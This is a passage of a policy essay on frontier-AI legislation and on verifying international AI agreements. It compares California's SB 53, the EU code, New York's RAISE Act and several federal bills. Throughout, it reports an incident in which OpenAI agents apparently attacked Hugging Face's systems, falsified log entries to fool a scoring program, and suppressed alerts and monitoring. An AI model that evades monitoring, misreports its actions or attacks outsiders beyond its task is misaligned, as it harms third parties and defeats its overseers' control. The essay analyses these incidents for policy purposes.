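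According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A law that depends on logs should therefore require developers to keep copies where their agents cannot reach them. It should also allow for delay. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

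### Why rivals resist inspection

California can subpoena OpenAI, but a government that suspects a rival state of a breach can inspect only what that state agrees to show. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the work of several arms control scholars to explain why this agreement is so hard to get.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. The argument can be reduced to two quantities. Let *m* be the least access that would reveal cheating in time, and *t* the most access that the inspected state can tolerate. The two sides can agree on inspections only if

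*m ≤ t*

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two properties of a technology that help determine these limits. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. When the two look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely, which raises *m*. The other is integration, which is how extensively the economy and the armed forces use the technology. When it is used everywhere, inspectors come across many unrelated secrets, which lowers *t*.

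Breaches involving missiles in fixed silos are relatively easy to detect, because satellites can observe the silos and they have little to do with ordinary industry. Biotechnology is harder to monitor, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspecting the factory around it may expose trade secrets. Chemical inspectors face a milder form of this problem. Governments have never accepted inspections of satellites' payloads.

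Both *m* and *t* depend partly on political judgement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two countries avoided the question in the treaty they signed that year by leaving out underground tests.

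### What an inspector could see

Daley applies this theory to training compute. The table's entries on tests and behaviour extend it by inference, partly from the July incident.

| | Training compute | Tested capability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector could see | Data centres, chips, power use, records of how the chips were used | Reported scores, or a model's answers if inspectors run the tests | Logs, incident reports, damage to outsiders |
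| What a state could hide | A run split between sites or disguised as other work | A stronger model, or skills that a model does not show under test | Incidents with no outside victim, altered logs, who was responsible |
| Telling military from civilian | Hard, because the same chips serve both | Very hard, because the same model serves both | Hard, because an accident can look like a deliberate attack |
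| Secrets at risk | How fast a country can mobilise computing power, and how its developers train models | How good the rival's best model is at dangerous tasks | Users' data, research methods, security weaknesses |
| When the evidence arrives | Before or during training | After at least some training | Usually after the act |

Training compute is tied to large physical objects, which makes a breach easier to detect. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would draw roughly 150 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. But it would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so an inspector who received records every three months might learn of the run only after the model existed. Daley makes the same point, arguing that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

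The country could also try to hide the training run by using only a tenth of the chips and reporting that they were answering customers' questions. The run would take 290 days, but the cluster's power use might hardly change. To catch this, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which might also reveal which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its training.

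Daley proposes "filterability", a design that separates the fact an inspector needs from everything else and lets the inspected side check what was collected. For example, a chip could produce cryptographic proof that a run stayed below the limit without revealing the model. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Better analysis may make agreement harder. A rival could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it has stronger AI to interpret them. A state that expects this will release less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

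Tested capability seems the hardest of the three for rival states to check. A state could report its own scores, but its rival would have little reason to believe them. To test the model properly, inspectors would need the version without refusals, which a government would least want a rival to use. The rival would also learn from the results how useful the model is for attacking its own networks. And the inspectors could not be sure they had been given the country's best model. A neutral laboratory that reported only whether a model had crossed the threshold would reveal less, provided both governments trusted it with their models.

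Behaviour differs from the other two because victims can supply some of the evidence without any inspection. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, just as other countries would detect a satellite's destruction by radar. But radar operators can usually tell who launched a missile, whereas nobody could connect OpenAI's agents to the attack until OpenAI searched its own systems. A government in the same position could stay silent, or call a deliberate attack an accident. Other countries might never learn of incidents that harm nobody outside, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, even though these early breaches would give the most warning.

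### The case against trying

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control agreements altogether. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They think any slowdown would help China because China is behind in advanced models and chips. On verification, they note that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that computing power, model parameters and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, manufacturing tools, cloud services and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. The article discloses that Claude largely wrote its middle section, which contains the main passage on verification.

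The point about inventory is strong against a treaty on uses or capabilities, since nothing visible changes when a model is put to a new use. It is weaker against a limit on training compute, because their policy also requires governments to keep track of chips and cloud services. They admit that current export controls have gaps. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments can close those gaps well enough to deny China advanced chips, they could use much of the same information to check compliance with a compute limit. Failure to close them would weaken both the export controls and the treaty.

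Supporters of a compute limit propose enforcing it in ways that don't depend on governments trusting one another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and hardware that would block computation beyond a set amount. It compares the hardware limits to taxes withheld from wages and later inspections to a tax audit. Cheating would then be physically difficult as well as illegal. The paper concedes that some of these mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready for use, and it does not assume that governments have the political will to adopt them. Until the hardware exists, the objection that China would cheat still largely holds.

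Daley responds by examining a less demanding agreement. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the declarations, but both could keep building more powerful models. Each might accept this to avoid being surprised by the other. The agreement would fail if one of them expected a lead in AI to become permanent, because the leader would then gain more from keeping its own runs secret than from being warned of the other's. Daley grants that verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists, which is close to Dodge and Hochberg's view of arms control. He disagrees with them about whether the two countries have such an interest now.

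Detecting a breach would not be enough by itself. Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and did not act. Daley therefore proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, from closer inspections to the loss of access to each other's markets.

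## Laws that combine thresholds with rules of conduct

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and the European Union have enacted use a threshold to define which developers they cover and rules of conduct to define what those developers must do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on one such rule, that developers should write, publish and follow a safety framework. Most of the proposals before Congress in late 2026 build on the same model.

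### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies its strictest rules to companies above set levels of compute and revenue. Each of these "large frontier developers" must publish a framework that explains which capability thresholds it uses to recognise a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models from theft, and how it handles models that it uses only internally. Developers set these capability thresholds themselves, and the state enforces a duty of conduct, which is to follow the published framework.

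Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The framework is the weak point, because a company can write one that contains few commitments it could break, and most of the frameworks published by 2025 were vague.

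The law's definition of catastrophic risk combines a size of harm with a kind of behaviour. According to the text that Counsel Stack publishes, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
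- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook doesn't create such a risk.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The table compares California's list with the list in the July 2026 text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

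| Incident | Main trigger | Must harm follow in California? | In the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | A person's act | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm | Yes | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | The model's behaviour | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring | The model's behaviour | No | No |

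The trigger in the last row is the most purely behavioural in SB 53, but it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

These details determine whether California would have been told about an event like the Hugging Face break-in. The attack apparently injured nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only as deception. The agents' falsified log entries support that classification, as does the fact that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit. But the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and a lawyer could argue that this was not an attempt to subvert the company's controls. Under the federal wording, the loss of control would be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft,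 the Great American AI Act, also required no actual harm but omitted deception.

### The European code and the RAISE Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a provider that doesn't sign still has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

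The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider considers the model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", such as access to tools. The propensities include acting lawlessly, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems.

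Providers must divide each risk into measurable tiers defined by a model's capabilities, and they may also include its propensities. Giving capabilities priority is probably sensible, since fine-tuning changes propensities much more easily.

Under the code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even if nobody is hurt, and the category expressly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. But the Act generally applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not cover an experimental model like the one that led the July attack.

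New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has nearly the same structure as SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, so New York, like California, can punish a company for concealing a danger or ignoring its own framework but has no specific power under the Act to stop a release.

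### Three federal bills

The three bills before Congress would all add such a power. They differ in what activates it.

| Bill | Trigger | Main duty | Who examines the model or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Compute, then revenue and AI spending | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Private organisations licensed by the government |
| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | Obtain approval first | Private organisations |
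| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment; a model's unintended act | Meet government standards; pay for harm to third parties | Government evaluators inside the company |

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This test leaves room for judgement, since a verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

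The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. These limits would protect developers from an official who acts on weak evidence, but they work better for a fault that a company can repair in three months than for a capability it can't remove.

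Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. They describe the bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Requiring approval before release reverses the FRONTIER Act's burden, because a model stays off the market until an official approves it. Delay then costs the developer money, which gives the developer a strong reason to supply evidence quickly. But a rule on release does not cover a model kept inside the company, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

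The SAFE AI Act draft also covers internal deployment. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had published an outline in November. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". The draft's liability rule responds directly to that kind of event. If a company's agents attack an outsider's computers without instructions, the victim could claim compensation from the developer. This behavioural trigger requires only an unintended act and an injured third party, so the law needs no list of forbidden acts. However, a developer still could not pay for a harm larger than its assets.

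Another part of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast developers' AI capabilities grow or what goes into development, and also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be fairly easy to check. If CAISI allowed each new model three times the training compute of the company's previous one, inspectors could compare the two totals. However, the company could still make faster progress through better algorithms. A limit on capabilities would include those gains, but benchmarks measure their size poorly. The draft's timetable is also slow. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months, or in mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill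 in January 2027.

Another Senate proposal sets no numerical threshold. The bill text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs, or "could be modified to" perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The definition also covers systems made of several models, which a compute threshold might miss if each model is small. But a developer could not know whether the law covered it without testing its models on every such task, and even then would have to guess what other people's modifications might add.

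### A waiting period and a voluntary accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

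The waiting period combines a capability threshold with a rule on use. It would start after a jump in a model's ability, but the company could keep testing the model, and the rule would restrict only its use in AI research. This targets self-improvement more narrowly than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to own a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The waiting period would work only if someone other than the developer decided what "much stronger" means. Inspectors would also need records of which models had written code or run experiments for a new one. AI already does much of that work, so it could be hard to distinguish helping to build a model from ordinary office use.

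The Trump administration has relied on promises instead. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

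The accord applies to whichever companies sign it, so it needs no compute figure or test score. That made it quick to arrange, but companies can stay out, and the commitments carry no penalty of their own.

### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law should decide which companies to regulate by the characteristics of the companies themselves. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development as a trigger, set at a figure such as $1 billion. They argue that training compute is a weak measure now that developers improve models in so many other ways. A company's research budget includes spending on all of those ways, and it is much harder to keep small while building leading systems.

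They also argued that much of the danger comes from how a company works. *Frontier AI Auditing*, to which both contributed along with many others, argues that risk arises from software, hardware and management together, so an auditor who tests one model in isolation may reach the wrong conclusion about the company. The July break-in supports this argument, because no measurement of the model would have revealed that staff would let the test continue after an alert.

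The July FRONTIER Act adopts part of the idea. It starts with compute, then selects developers by their revenue and AI spending over three years. "Large" developers have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, while "very large" ones have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The table applies the different tests to four invented companies and gives each company's three-year totals.

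| Company | Trained a model above 10²⁶? | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July) | Spending above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, $6 billion spent on AI | Yes | Lighter duties | Lightest tier | Covered |
| $100 million in revenue, $2 billion spent | Yes | Lighter duties | Large | Not covered |
| $30 billion in revenue, $30 billion spent | Yes | Heaviest duties | Very large | Covered |
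| $30 billion in revenue, $6 billion spent | No | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The first company resembles Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's research is, and spending is a better one.

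Critics of company-based coverage can point to the last row. That company might spend its money on self-driving cars or on choosing advertisements, and would then face rules meant for other kinds of companies unless the law made exceptions. A more serious problem is that a small company could fine-tune a downloaded model into a dangerous one for very little money, and a spending test would not cover it. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, staff and chip purchases. A law would have to specify which of these costs count, and a regulator would have trouble checking a foreign company's accounts.

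A company might also divide its work among several firms. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both add up the figures of affiliates (companies under common control), which blocks the simplest way of doing this but would not block a contract between independent firms. Company-based coverage therefore suits duties about management, security and internal use. For a known danger that a small team could create, regulators would still need a prohibition that applies to everyone, as the ban on chemical weapons does.

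### Who can change a threshold

All of these numbers will need revision. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for changes to the metric as well as its value, because a better measure may replace compute. Existing laws and bills make different bodies responsible for these revisions.

| Law or bill | Who decides | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year from 2027 |
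| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Parliament or the member governments have three months to object, and can take three more |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Review at least every two years; increases only |
| US Senate testing bill, 2025 | Congress | The Energy Secretary proposes a definition and Congress must approve it |

Legislatures are slow to change a definition, but they have to defend the change in public. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Senate bill requires a joint resolution for a new definition, which is nearly as hard to pass as another law. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 leaves that decision to the legislature. The Commission can change the compute threshold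 and add benchmarks and other indicators, which comes closest to what Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must take into account advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but may only raise it. A review after two years and the required delay of at least 180 days add up to about two and a half years. If algorithms keep doubling the effect of compute every nine months, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 10²⁵ by then. The Under Secretary would have no power to include such models, even after recognising that they had become dangerous.

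The restriction stops a regulator from extending its own authority to small companies and universities without asking Congress. But it also means that lobbying can only raise the threshold. American export limits on computers rose under similar pressure. A fairer safeguard would let the official lower the threshold too, with published reasons and a chance for Congress to object, much as the EU does. The July bill already requires the Under Secretary to publish the basis for each review.

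Revision needs staff as well as legal authority. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Great American AI Act draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The July bill assigned most of its work to the new Under Secretary without comparable provisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about an OpenAI plan that depends on CAISI, arguing that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only to the extent that the agency has the people and tools to test them.

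### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, in this case through rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. Fixed costs do favour large companies. A $20 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 4% for one that earns $500 million.

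Sacks had made a similar accusation in October 2025. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer for companies well below the threshold, but less so for a rival about to cross it. The November plan would also burden the leaders, since a company a few months ahead could lose much of its lead during a 90-day wait if its rivals did not have to wait too.

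Critics on the other side worry that companies will use their influence to get weak rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent and could forestall stronger laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism. This episode is better evidence of self-interest than the November plan, which would give the government more power over Anthropic's own training.

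A company's motives matter less if it can't choose its examiner. Under the July FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on them every year. But the largest developers would still select the verifier and could favour a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts to discourage this, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a non-profit body to supervise the auditors under government-approved standards. American accountants have had a supervisor of this kind since the Enron scandal. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading developers. The SAFE AI Act draft adopts this approach, which removes the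 developer's choice of examiner but leaves the examiners exposed to pressure from whichever administration employs them.
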